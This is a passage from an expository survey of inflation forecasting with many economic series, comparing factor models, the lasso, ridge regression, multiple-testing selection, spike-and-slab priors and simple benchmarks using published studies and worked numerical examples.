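Their simulations also show how far results from a finite panel can be from the limit. They scored how close the two forecasts were, with 1 meaning identical. With 250 series, 100 periods and five factors, the simplest design scored 0.96. When they combined lagged effects, persistent and correlated noise, drifting loadings and many irrelevant series, the score fell to 0.57, even with the correct number of factors. In a simpler design with 100 series, 100 periods and ten factors, the score was 0.83 with the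 correct number of factors but 0.16 with the Bai–Ng criterion given above, which kept far too few.

### When similar series add little

The condition that noise be only weakly correlated across series is doubtful for real panels, because researchers build them from whatever agencies publish, and agencies publish many closely related series. Boivin and Ng removed the common factors from 147 US series and examined the remaining noise. For 115 of the series, the noise had a correlation above 0.5 with the noise of at least one other series. For two stock-market indexes, the correlation was 0.99.

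An exact duplicate is useless, since its noise cancels nothing. More generally, if every pair of noises has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

which stays above $\rho\sigma^2$ however many series there are. With $\rho = 0.1$, averaging 147 series removes only as much noise as averaging nine independent ones. Boivin and Ng's correlations did average about 0.1 in absolute size, although negative ones partly offset positive ones, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

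Adding very noisy series can make the estimate of a common factor less accurate. The average of ten series, each with a noise variance of 1, has a noise variance of 0.10. Adding ten series with a noise variance of 4 raises that to $50/400$, or 0.125. Principal components give less weight to series that share little with the rest, but they do not weight series by their noise as an ideal estimator would.

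Boivin and Ng tested whether this affected forecasts by dropping the series whose noise most resembled another's, and later by extracting factors from one type of series at a time. The table gives the errors of their year-ahead forecasts from 1971 to 1997, relative to those of an autoregression with four lags.

| Series used to estimate the factors | Number | CPI inflation | Industrial production |
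|---|---|---|---|
| All | 147 | 0.734 | 0.632 |
| Without the closest relatives | 71 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Without the second-closest either | 33 | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| The 71, chosen on earlier data only | 71 | 0.771 | 0.661 |
| The 33, chosen on earlier data only | 33 | 0.794 | 0.715 |
| Output, jobs, sales and consumption | 60 | 0.789 | 1.009 |
| Prices, money, interest and exchange rates | 46 | 1.024 | 0.585 |
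| Housing, inventories, orders and shares | 41 | 0.800 | 1.019 |

For the CPI, 33 series did about as well as 147. But Boivin and Ng chose which series to drop using correlations from the whole period. When they used only data from before each forecast, the smaller panels did worse than the full one. They also tried measuring the noise with three factors instead of six. The panel of 71 series then had a slight lead, at 0.721, but this also disappeared when they used only data from before each forecast. So most of the extra series added little to inflation forecasts, but there is hardly any evidence that they made the forecasts less accurate. Smaller panels mainly improved forecasts of real activity.

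Irrelevant series seem to be less harmful than near-duplicates. In one of Stock and Watson's simulations, a quarter of the 333 series were unrelated to the factors, yet the forecasts were as good as those from the 250 relevant series alone.

### Factors chosen with inflation in mind

Principal components summarise the panel without using future inflation, so the movements that dominate the panel may not be the ones that help forecast inflation. In Boivin and Ng's data, the first three factors explained only 8 per cent of the variance of the CPI series, while the first six explained 68 per cent. A forecaster who kept only the first three would have dropped most of what the panel had in common with consumer prices.

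In the table above, factors from output, jobs, sales and consumption cut the inflation forecast error by a fifth compared with the autoregression. Factors from prices, money and interest rates gave slightly worse forecasts than the autoregression, even though they seem the obvious choice. Boivin and Ng's explanation is that past inflation already contains most of what these nominal series could add. For forecasting industrial production, the nominal series were the useful ones instead.

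A better approach is to check whether each series helps predict inflation beyond what past inflation already predicts. Bai and Ng did this in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* (2006), with 132 US series from 1960 to 2003. They regressed future inflation on its own lags and one series at a time, and kept the series whose coefficients passed a significance test. They then extracted factors from these series and forecast as before. In another version, they ranked all the series together, using a method related to the lasso, and extracted factors from the top 30. They repeated the selection every month, so the chosen series could change.

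The list depended heavily on the forecast horizon. Under the loosest test, about half of the series passed in more than 80 per cent of the months at a one-year horizon, compared with 17 per cent of the series at a one-month horizon. Interest rates were prominent among the best predictors one month ahead, while the real money stock (M2 adjusted for inflation), housing starts and employment did better a year ahead.

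In every period and at every horizon, some alternative beat ordinary components. This alone is weak evidence, because Bai and Ng tried about a dozen methods with several settings each, and one of them would often have won by luck. The stronger evidence is that the same approach, taking factors from the 30 best candidates among the series and their squares, generally came first at 6, 12 and 24 months. Bai and Ng put the typical improvement at "10 basis points", apparently meaning 0.10 on the relative mean squared error. One month ahead, no method did much better than an autoregression. The tests used revised data, but a forecaster working at the time would have had to choose the series using noisier figures.

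### Factors without names

A forecaster may be unable to say what a factor represents in economic terms. The sum and difference of two factors fit a panel exactly as well as the factors themselves, provided the loadings change to match, so the data cannot show which pair is right. Principal component analysis chooses one set of factors by convention, requiring each to be uncorrelated with the others and to explain as much of the remaining variance as possible. These requirements do not ensure that a factor corresponds to something like "demand" or "oil".

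The forecast is the same whichever version of the factors the forecaster uses, because the regression coefficients adjust to it. Stock and Watson made this point in defence of the method. The choice of version matters more to a central bank that has to explain its forecast to the public.

Forecasters can partly interpret a component by working out how much each series contributed to it, because the component is a weighted sum of the series. In the example with three series, a coefficient of 0.3 on the component means a coefficient of 0.17 on each series. With 128 series, the contributions are small and numerous, but forecasters can add them up by group. Boivin and Ng also tried one factor from each of their three groups. This made the factors much easier to name, but the relative error for the CPI rose from 0.734 to 0.789.

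### Non-linear compression

Principal components can only add series in fixed proportions. If the series behave differently in a crisis, a more flexible method of compression might preserve useful information. Hauzenberger, Huber and Klieber tested this on real-time vintages of FRED-MD in *Real-time inflation forecasting using non-linear dimension reduction techniques* (2023). They compressed 104 series, with twelve monthly values of each, into 5, 15 or 30 factors and re-estimated every model on the latest twenty years of data.

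Two of the methods did well. The first squares every standardised value before extracting the components, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 3 becomes 9. The resulting factors barely move in calm months and jump in turbulent ones, but they no longer distinguish a boom from a slump, because $-3$ also becomes 9. The second is an autoencoder, a neural network that reduces the panel to a few numbers and adjusts its weights to reconstruct the original series from them as closely as possible. With only linear steps, it would produce essentially the same factors as principal components.

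The table gives root mean squared errors for 2002 to 2019 relative to an autoregression with fixed coefficients. The ranges cover versions of the forecasting equation with fixed or drifting coefficients and two kinds of shrinkage. The ranges for ordinary components also cover all three choices for the number of factors.

| Method | One month ahead | One quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 0.98 | 0.89 |
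| Ordinary components | 0.97–1.02 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Squared components, 5 factors | 0.89–0.92 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer, 30 factors | 0.80–0.84 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Weighted average of all the compression models | 0.82–0.83 | 0.79 |

Ordinary components did no better than an autoregression one month ahead. Their advantage at one quarter is about the same as a forecaster could get without a panel, by letting an autoregression's coefficients drift. The non-linear methods improved on both, but not reliably. The autoencoder did worse with fewer factors, and its ratio one month ahead was 0.97 to 0.99 with 5 factors instead of 30. Squared components, in contrast, did worse with more factors. Several more elaborate methods gained little or nothing over ordinary components.

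A forecaster in 2002 could not have known which version to use, so Hauzenberger and colleagues also combined the models, giving more weight each month to those that had recently forecast well. The combined forecast was nearly as accurate as the best single model both one month and one quarter ahead, which suggests that the gains did not come only from choosing the best model afterwards. One month ahead, the autoencoder had most of the weight for much of the period. During the financial crisis the weight shifted towards components that used squared values, and ordinary components had almost none at any time. Both horizons are much shorter than those that matter most to central banks, but Bai and Ng's results with squared series also suggest gains at a year or two.

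## Choosing a few predictors or weighting many lightly

A forecast based on common factors gives some weight to every series in the panel. A forecaster can instead keep only the few series that predict inflation best. Economists call the first kind of model dense and the second sparse, and they disagree about which suits economic data better.

### Sparse and dense models

Take a linear forecasting equation with $K$ candidate predictors:

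$$y_t = \beta_1x_{1t} + \dots + \beta_Kx_{Kt} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the change in inflation over the year after month $t$, measured from its average. Let $s$ be the number of non-zero coefficients. The model is sparse if $s$ is small compared with $K$, and dense if most of the coefficients are non-zero, even if they are small. There is no agreed cut-off, but an equation that uses 5 of 128 series is clearly sparse.

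Whether a model is sparse depends on what counts as a predictor. A forecast from one principal component has a single coefficient on that component but implies a coefficient on each of the 128 series used to build it. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, point out that researchers can always find, after the fact, some combination of the series that makes a model sparse. Asking whether a model is sparse therefore only makes sense for predictors fixed beforehand, and they use the original series.

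### Ridge regression and the lasso

Both methods choose the coefficients that minimise the average squared error on past data plus a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression penalises their squares:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(y_t - \sum_{i=1}^{K} b_ix_{it}\Bigr)^2 + k\sum_{i=1}^{K} b_i^2$$

The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) penalises their absolute values:

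$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(y_t - \sum_{i=1}^{K} b_ix_{it}\Bigr)^2 + 2\theta\sum_{i=1}^{K} |b_i|$$

The forecaster standardises the predictors first, so that the penalty does not depend on their units. If the predictors are also uncorrelated with each other, each coefficient has a simple solution in terms of its least-squares estimate $\hat b_i$:

$$b_i^{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\hat b_i}{1+k}, \qquad b_i^{\text{lasso}} = \text{sign}(\hat b_i)\,\max\bigl(|\hat b_i| - \theta,\ 0\bigr)$$

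Suppose the estimates for three predictors are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. Ridge regression with $k = 0.25$ divides each by 1.25, which gives 0.40, 0.16 and 0.04. The lasso with $\theta = 0.10$ subtracts 0.10 from each but stops at zero, which gives 0.40, 0.10 and 0.

The lasso drops the third predictor because the lasso penalty rises steeply even near zero. Raising the predictor's coefficient from 0 to 0.01 reduces the squared error by 0.0009 but adds 0.002 to the lasso penalty. The same change adds only 0.000025 to the ridge penalty, so ridge keeps the predictor.

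Ridge regression also keeps the coefficients in proportion. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, a 2022 paper on large vector autoregressions, compares methods with Hoyer's measure of sparseness, which is 0 when all the coefficients are equally large and 1 when only one is non-zero:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt K - \sum|b_i|\big/\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}{\sqrt K - 1}$$

The least-squares and ridge estimates in the example both score 0.47, and the lasso estimates score 0.71.

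Forecasters usually set the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the past into, say, ten blocks, estimate the equation on nine of them and measure its errors on the tenth. After doing this for each block in turn, they choose the penalty with the smallest errors. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, warn that the usual justification assumes independent observations and stable relations, which economic data rarely provide. (The elastic net combines the two penalties.)

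### Two nearly identical series

The simple formulas no longer hold when predictors are correlated, and the lasso's choices can become arbitrary. Suppose two series have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the target. With the same threshold of 0.10, the lasso gives the first series a coefficient of 0.40 and the second a coefficient of zero. If the two correlations with the target were swapped, the coefficients would swap too.

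With 240 independent observations, the gap between two such correlations has a sampling error of almost 0.01, as large as the gap, so slightly different data could easily reverse the choice. Ridge regression gives the two series coefficients of 0.24 and 0.20 in the first case and 0.20 and 0.24 in the second. If the two series were identical, the lasso would have no unique answer, because every way of dividing 0.40 between them (such as 0.40 and 0, or 0.10 and 0.30) has the same fit and penalty.

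The forecast hardly depends on which series the lasso keeps. When both are one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 0.40 either way. Real panels contain many pairs like this, such as stock-market indexes and overlapping counts of employees.

The lasso can also select a series that has no effect of its own. Suppose the target depends on two unrelated series, each with a coefficient of 0.3, and a third series has a correlation of 0.6 with both. The third series' covariance with the target is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.36$, compared with 0.30 for each true predictor. If the forecaster starts with a high penalty and lowers it, the third series enters first. Pesaran and Smith give a condition under which the lasso can find the right set. Here it requires the third series' correlations with the true predictors to add up to less than 1, but they add up to 1.2. Forecasters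 can't check the condition in practice because they would need to know the true predictors.

### Testing one series at a time

Another way to select predictors is to test each candidate separately, with a threshold that rises with the number of candidates. Chudik, Kapetanios and Pesaran introduced a version of this in 2018 called one covariate at a time, multiple testing (OCMT). In outline:

1. Regress the target on one candidate, plus any variables the forecaster has decided to include regardless, such as past inflation. Do this for all $K$ candidates.
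2. Keep every candidate whose $t$-statistic (its coefficient divided by its standard error) is larger in absolute size than

$$c = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{0.05}{2K}\right)$$

3. Put the surviving candidates into one ordinary regression and forecast with it.

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The threshold is 1.96 for one candidate series, 3.30 for 52 and 3.55 for 128. It rises with the number of candidates to keep the chance of even one useless series passing at about 5 per cent.

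With 240 observations and a standardised target, the three predictors in the example have $t$-statistics of 8.9, 3.1 and 0.8. The second passes the threshold of 2.39 for three candidates but fails the higher threshold for 52, even though the evidence for it is the same.

OCMT tends to keep whole groups of similar series, because each passes when tested alone. Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri (2026), in *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing*, propose adding one series at a time instead. The forecaster tests all the candidates, adds only the one with the largest $t$-statistic, then retests the others with that series already in the equation. The search ends when no remaining candidate passes. In an application to US air pollution, OCMT selected ten economic series and the new method selected one, building permits in the Midwest. After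 removing the effect of the variables included in every equation, eight of the other nine series had correlations with Midwest permits above 0.91 in absolute value.

### Averaging over many models

The methods so far produce a single equation. A spike-and-slab model instead assigns a probability to every possible set of predictors. It is a Bayesian method, which means that the forecaster starts with a prior, a distribution describing which coefficients are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior using the data. The prior for each coefficient is

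$$\beta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \\ \text{a draw from } N(0,\ \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the equation. The spike is the probability of exactly zero, and the slab is the normal distribution. A small $q$ makes the model sparse, and a small $\gamma$ shrinks the coefficients that remain.

An algorithm moves through the possible sets of predictors, adding and removing series so that it visits each set in proportion to its posterior probability. A series' inclusion probability is the share of visits in which it is present. The forecast averages over all the visits, so it allows for uncertainty about which series belong.

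With $q = 0.5$ and a slab with a standard deviation of 0.3, the inclusion probabilities in the example are almost 100 per cent, 99 per cent and 21 per cent. The table compares the average coefficients with those from the other methods.

| Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | OCMT, 3 candidates | OCMT, 52 candidates | Spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
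| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Ridge regression is the special case where $q = 1$. The lasso also corresponds to a prior, one with a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails than the normal distribution.

A random forest averages over models too, but it does not use a linear equation. The forecaster builds it as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of past months, with repetition allowed.
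2. Pick a few predictors at random, and find the one predictor and cut-off that best divide the months into two groups with different average outcomes. The first cut might separate months with unemployment below 5 per cent from the rest.
3. Divide each group again in the same way, with a fresh random choice of predictors, until the groups are small. The result is a tree.
4. Repeat these steps to grow several hundred trees.
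5. Find the group in each tree that matches current conditions, and average the outcomes of those groups:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat y_b$$

where $\hat y_b$ is the forecast from tree $b$ and $B$ is the number of trees. A tree can represent an effect that depends on circumstances, such as oil prices mattering more when unemployment is low. Each tree may use only a few predictors, but the whole forest usually uses many.

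### The "illusion of sparsity"

Ridge regression and the lasso cannot show whether economic data support a dense or a sparse model, because a forecaster who uses either method has already chosen one or the other. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri used a spike-and-slab prior because it allows both. They treated every value of $q$, the probability that a predictor is included, as equally likely beforehand, and did the same for the share of the target's variance that the predictors explain together. With that share held fixed, a model with more predictors must have smaller coefficients. For example, if the predictors are standardised and together explain half the variance, a typical coefficient is 0.09 times the standard deviation of the noise in a model with 130 predictors, and 0.28 times in a model with 13.

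They applied the method to six well-known data sets, none of which has inflation as its target.

| Target | Candidate predictors | Observations | Size of model the data favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 30 predictors |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 countries | All |
| US share returns above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | All, but only marginally |
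| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate number |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
| Court rulings on property seizures | 138 | 312 | All |

Only the murder data pointed to a small and fairly definite set of predictors. One of the 284 variables, the square of income, had an inclusion probability of 65 per cent, the next had about 10 per cent, and the rest were much lower. In the other five cases, the posterior did not consistently leave out any group of series. Giannone and colleagues emphasise that this was true even for industrial production, where the favoured models use less than a quarter of the candidates. Many different sets of about 30 series fit almost equally well.

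They called the apparent clarity of sparse models an "illusion of sparsity". A researcher who assumes beforehand that $q$ is low will find a clearer pattern, but partly because of that assumption. They also tested forecasts out of sample. For industrial production, they started with data up to 1969 and added a year at a time. Models limited to five or ten predictors generally forecast worse than an average over models of all sizes, and the single best small model usually did even worse.

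They tested whether their method was biased towards large models by using artificial data with 100 candidate predictors and 200 observations, in which 5, 10 or all 100 of the candidates mattered. Their estimates of how many mattered were usually close to the truth. When the predictors together explained only 5 per cent of the variance, the estimates tended to be too low, which is a bias towards small models. The lasso greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 mattered, because it set many small but real coefficients to zero.

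They found a potential problem relevant to economic panels. If a few true predictors are highly correlated with many useless series, a combination of the useless series can stand in for the true predictors, so the posterior may favour a dense model even though the truth is sparse. Giannone and colleagues reply that the two models are nearly equivalent in that case, so it is unclear whether favouring the dense one is a mistake. That reply is fair if the aim is to forecast, but less so if it is to find out which series matter.

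### Replies

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, a response to an earlier draft, Fava and Lopes (2020) argued that the normal slab itself pushes the results towards density. If the slab is concentrated near zero, including a series with a tiny coefficient is almost the same as excluding it, so the data can hardly distinguish the two. In the three-predictor example, a series whose estimated coefficient is exactly zero has an inclusion probability of 15 per cent when the slab has a standard deviation of 0.3, but 42 per cent when the standard deviation is 0.05. A high inclusion probability may therefore mean only that including the series does no harm.

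To test for this, they added two columns of random numbers to five of the data sets and estimated the model again. The inclusion probabilities were:

| Data set | First random series | Second random series |
|---|---|---|
| Murder rates | 2% | 4% |
| Industrial production | 12% | 21% |
| Court rulings | 20% | 19% |
| Economic growth | 56% | 55% |
| Share returns above Treasury bills | 71% | 48% |

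The last two rows undermine the evidence for density in those data sets, although Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random series for each. The result for industrial production, the closest of the six targets to inflation, is more reassuring.

In their other main experiment, Fava and Lopes replaced the normal slab with a $t$-distribution, whose fatter tails make large coefficients more plausible. With the fattest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production had inclusion probabilities above 50 per cent, and they suggest that a researcher could interpret those 7 as a sparse model. For the court rulings, the number of predictors above 50 per cent fell from 106 of 138 to 30.

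But counting the series above 50 per cent does not measure the size of a typical model. If all 130 series had an inclusion probability of 23 per cent, the average model would contain about 30 predictors, yet no series would pass 50 per cent. The final version of the original study also reports similar results when the coefficients are drawn from a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, which likewise has fatter tails. Fava and Lopes agree with the study's advice that researchers should not assume sparsity without strong statistical evidence, but disagree with it about whether the spike-and-slab estimates can show that the data are dense.

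Two studies of vector autoregressions make the choice look less important for forecasting. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs: Sparse or dense? It depends!* finds that the ranking of sparse and dense priors changes with the data and the set-up of the comparison. *Hierarchical Regularizers for Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregressions* (2021) uses simulations in which the true model starts sparse and gradually becomes denser. The mean squared error of the paper's sparse estimator stayed roughly constant and rose a little only when every coefficient was non-zero, but the estimator became noticeably worse at detecting which series were related within the same period.

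Shrinkage also matters in more recent work with neural networks. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, used 130 US monthly series to forecast the whole range of likely outcomes for unemployment one month ahead. They tried up to two layers of non-linear processing, chose the design and the strength of the shrinkage penalty using forecasts for 1980 to 1999, and tested the result on later years. Shrinkage was essential, but non-linearity improved accuracy only slightly.

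This is weaker evidence about inflation than it may seem, because the study mainly forecast the change in unemployment, with industrial production and a one-year horizon as checks, and used revised data. Chi and colleagues also used only a ridge-type penalty, partly because of the "illusion of sparsity" study, whose first author, Domenico Giannone, is one of their co-authors. Their results are therefore not an independent comparison of sparse and dense models. They do cite a 2008 study by Christine De Mol and colleagues, in which the lasso forecast about as well as ridge regression but its choice of predictors was unstable.

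### Selecting predictors of inflation

Pesaran and Smith tested selection methods on UK inflation, measured over four quarters, from the first quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023. They had 52 candidate predictors, made up of 26 series and the change in each, covering demand, wages, money, interest rates, commodity prices and foreign economies. They repeated the selection every quarter, using all the data since 1979. As benchmarks, they used two simple equations. The first used UK inflation and its latest change, and the second added trade-weighted inflation among the UK's trading partners and its latest change.

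The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points, with the average number of predictors in brackets. The testing method was a version of OCMT that allows for common factors when testing each series.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK inflation only | 0.91 (2) | 1.60 (2) | 3.25 (2) |
| UK and foreign inflation | 0.79 (4) | 1.38 (4) | 2.99 (4) |
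| Lasso, free choice | 0.97 (8.1) | 1.41 (6.1) | 3.01 (5.2) |
| UK inflation, plus lasso | 0.96 (8.2) | 2.87 (13.5) | 4.34 (9.5) |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus lasso | 0.88 (12.4) | 2.92 (16.3) | 4.50 (9.9) |
| UK inflation, plus testing | 0.92 (2.2) | 1.68 (4.5) | 2.46 (6.2) |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus testing | 0.79 (4.0) | 1.42 (5.0) | 3.25 (5.8) |
| Bank of England | 1.33 | 1.70 | 3.00 |

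None of the other methods tested forecast inflation one or two quarters ahead better than the four predictors that Pesaran and Smith had chosen themselves. They made that choice after inflation had surged around the world, when the importance of foreign inflation was easy to see. But the lasso, with no predictors fixed in advance, also selected foreign inflation in every sample, including those that ended in 2019, so a forecaster could have identified it before the surge.

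The best result at four quarters, 2.46, looks like luck. In most quarters the testing method added between three and seven series to the equation for UK inflation. On data up to the second quarter of 2021 it added 12, and the resulting equation forecast very high inflation for the second quarter of 2022, which is what happened. The lasso looks unlucky in 2020. It selected a measure of the output gap just as output collapsed in the first lockdown, and predicted a large fall in inflation that did not happen.

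Thirteen forecasts from one extraordinary period are not enough to establish a ranking, and Pesaran and Smith did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The comparison with the Bank of England is also uneven, because the Bank made its forecasts at the time, while the statistical methods used a data file compiled later.

Kapetanios and colleagues forecast quarterly US CPI inflation from 200 series in FRED-QD, the quarterly counterpart of FRED-MD. The table gives mean squared errors over 36 forecasts of average inflation, relative to a benchmark forecast that inflation would stay at its rate in the latest quarter. The average number of selected predictors is again in brackets. MCP and SCAD are relatives of the lasso that penalise large coefficients less heavily.

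| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting with multiple testing | 0.61 (2.0) | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.59 (4.3) |
| OCMT | 0.71 (4.8) | 0.70 (6.0) | 0.56 (6.6) |
| Lasso | 0.75 (0.9) | 1.14 (2.2) | 1.02 (3.5) |
| MCP | 0.81 (5.9) | 0.60 (4.6) | 0.52 (8.1) |
| SCAD | 0.70 (9.5) | 0.88 (12.0) | 0.43 (11.0) |
| Autoregression with four lags | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

One quarter ahead, the boosting method was the most accurate. Two quarters ahead, it was almost exactly as accurate as MCP but used about one predictor, while MCP used between four and five. Four quarters ahead, the larger models did better, and SCAD had the lowest error with 11 predictors.

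The ratios look better than they should, because inflation in a single quarter is a noisier benchmark than the past year's average. The results also changed a lot with a small change to the equation. The selected models above contain no past inflation. When Kapetanios and colleagues required the boosting equation to include the latest change in inflation, its relative error at four quarters was 0.53, but it was 1.67 when they required the latest two changes.

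These two inflation studies show that a few predictors can sometimes do as well as ten. They don't establish whether sparse or dense models are better, because all their selection methods are sparse and they didn't test ridge regression or factor forecasts.

### Good forecasts and the right series

Suppose a forecaster reports that the lasso selected wages and money growth as predictors of inflation. This could mean that an equation with those two series forecasts well, which an out-of-sample test can check. It could also mean that wages and money growth matter for inflation and that the omitted series do not. A successful forecast is only weak evidence for the second claim. If two series are nearly identical, the lasso forecasts about equally well whichever one it keeps. A series can also matter but not be worth including, if its effect is too small to outweigh the error added by estimating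 its coefficient.

Researchers can check both claims in simulations, where they know the true predictors. Kapetanios and colleagues generated data with four true predictors among 100 to 300 candidates, in 108 different designs. When they chose the lasso's penalty to minimise cross-validation error, the lasso selected exactly the right four in 0.7 per cent of samples in the median design. A stronger penalty raised this to 37 per cent. The figure was 89 per cent for their own method, 80 per cent for MCP and 77 per cent for SCAD, but none of these three consistently forecast better than the others.

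The US inflation results need similar caution. On the full sample, the boosting method selected the three-month Treasury bill rate and the real money stock, but no measure of the labour market. Growth in the real money stock is money growth minus inflation, and this equation did not include past inflation, so the series may have been selected partly because it contains that missing information. The selection therefore does not establish that money drives inflation or that unemployment does not.

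Even the correct predictors may not cause inflation, and some causes of inflation are not useful for forecasting it. Pesaran and Smith added changes in the oil price to an equation for forecasting UK inflation one quarter ahead. The oil price change in the quarter being forecast had a $t$-statistic of 3.9, but the change in the quarter before had one of only 1.4. Oil prices clearly help to explain UK inflation, but to use the same-quarter change, a forecaster would first have to forecast the oil price.

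## Whether many series beat a simple forecast

A forecast gain is the percentage by which a method reduces the error of a stated benchmark forecast:

$$\text{gain} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{method's error}}{\text{benchmark's error}}\right)$$

The error can be the mean squared error, its square root, or the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign. This choice affects the size of the gain, but the benchmark, the years tested, the forecast horizon and the vintage of the data matter more, because changing any of them can turn a gain into a loss.

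### Which simple forecast to beat

Suppose annual inflation varies around 2 per cent, and each year's deviation is independent of the last and has variance $v$. Always forecasting 2 per cent gives an expected squared error of $v$. A random walk forecasts last year's rate, so its error includes both years' deviations and its expected squared error is $2v$. If a method used 128 series only to estimate that inflation averages 2 per cent, its expected squared error would be 0.5 times the random walk's, but the series other than inflation would have contributed nothing to that improvement.

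Atkeson and Ohanian tested Phillips curve forecasts from a textbook NAIRU model, two models similar to Stock and Watson's, and the Federal Reserve Board, and found none more accurate than the random walk. None was better than a coin flip at predicting changes in the inflation rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* (2002) discussed the result alongside evidence that the short-run Phillips curve is unstable. But Atkeson and Ohanian tested only one-year-ahead forecasts for 1984 to 1999, and later work showed that their result "depends rather delicately" on both the horizon and the period, as Stock and Watson put it in their survey.

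The benchmark that has held up better is the model of a slow trend plus passing noise, from Stock and Watson (2006), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, which became a journal article in 2007. If the trend and the noise each had a constant variance, the best estimate of the trend would eventually follow a simple rule:

$$\hat\tau_t = \hat\tau_{t-1} + k\,(\pi_t - \hat\tau_{t-1}), \qquad k = \frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}$$

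where $q$ is the variance of changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise. Suppose the estimated trend is 2 per cent and inflation comes in at 4. If $q = 1$, then $k$ is 0.62 and the forecast rises to 3.2 per cent. If $q = 0.01$, then $k$ is 0.10 and the forecast rises only to 2.2.

Stock and Watson let the logarithms of both variances take a random step each quarter, so $k$ changes too. It rises when recent movements in inflation have tended to last and falls when they have tended to reverse. The model's one fixed parameter is the variance of those random steps. In their survey they set it at 0.04, so each variance typically changes by about 20 per cent a quarter. They concluded that forecasts using other series had difficulty improving on this model.

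The random walk is roughly what the rule gives when $k = 0.25$. The rule then gives the latest four quarters weights of 0.25, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.11, and earlier quarters share the rest. The random walk gives each of the four a weight of 0.25. The random walk should therefore do well when the best $k$ is moderate and badly at other times, which probably explains part of its uneven record.

Whether inflation has become harder to forecast depends on the benchmark. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* confirms that since the mid-1980s it has been difficult to improve on an ordinary autoregression with Phillips curve models. But it finds little change in their performance relative to a noncausal autoregression, in which inflation depends on its future values as well as its past ones.

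### Gains that come and go

Earlier studies had used different periods, price indexes and benchmarks, so in their 2008 survey Stock and Watson compared forecasting models again on one data set. They tested 157 models and 35 combinations of models on five measures of US inflation, using quarterly data from 1953 to early 2008. One was Robert Gordon's "triangle" model, in which inflation depends on its own past, unemployment, and supply shocks such as changes in import prices. It uses 24 quarters of past inflation, and to forecast inflation a year ahead, the forecaster must first forecast unemployment, food and energy prices, and import prices.

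The survey's main result is that measures of economic activity bring only "episodic" gains in forecasting inflation, as when the Phillips curve recovered in the late 1990s. On average over the fifteen years before the survey, it was very hard to beat the best univariate forecast, which uses only past inflation, by adding any other series. This is consistent with Stock and Watson's more favourable results of 1999, which came partly from the 1970s and early 1980s, when unemployment helped predict inflation.

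Episodes like these are much easier to find afterwards. Stock and Watson measured each model's accuracy at a given date with a weighted average of its squared errors over the 15 quarters centred on that date, which includes errors from the following seven quarters. A forecaster at the time would have had only past errors, and the most recent year-ahead forecast they could check would have been made a year earlier.

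The survey used revised data, which may have made some of the activity measures look better at forecasting inflation than they were. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* found that hindsight had this effect on output gaps.

### Why calm periods favour simple forecasts

Suppose that the change in inflation over the next year is

$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = b\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

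where $x_t$ is the gap between unemployment and the NAIRU, and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable with variance $s^2$. A forecast of no change has an expected squared error of $b^2\,\text{Var}(x) + s^2$. The Phillips curve removes the $b^2\,\text{Var}(x)$ part but adds the cost of estimating $b$. Take $b = -0.5$ and $s = 1$, and suppose that estimation adds 10 per cent to the squared error.

| | Turbulent period | Calm period |
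|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the unemployment gap (points) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared error of the no-change forecast | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Squared error of the Phillips curve | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Relative mean squared error | 0.55 | 1.04 |

The effect of unemployment on inflation, $b$, is the same in both periods. But in the calm period unemployment moves so little that including it removes less forecast error than estimating $b$ adds. The same happens if $b$ shrinks, for example because the central bank offsets the effect of unemployment on inflation.

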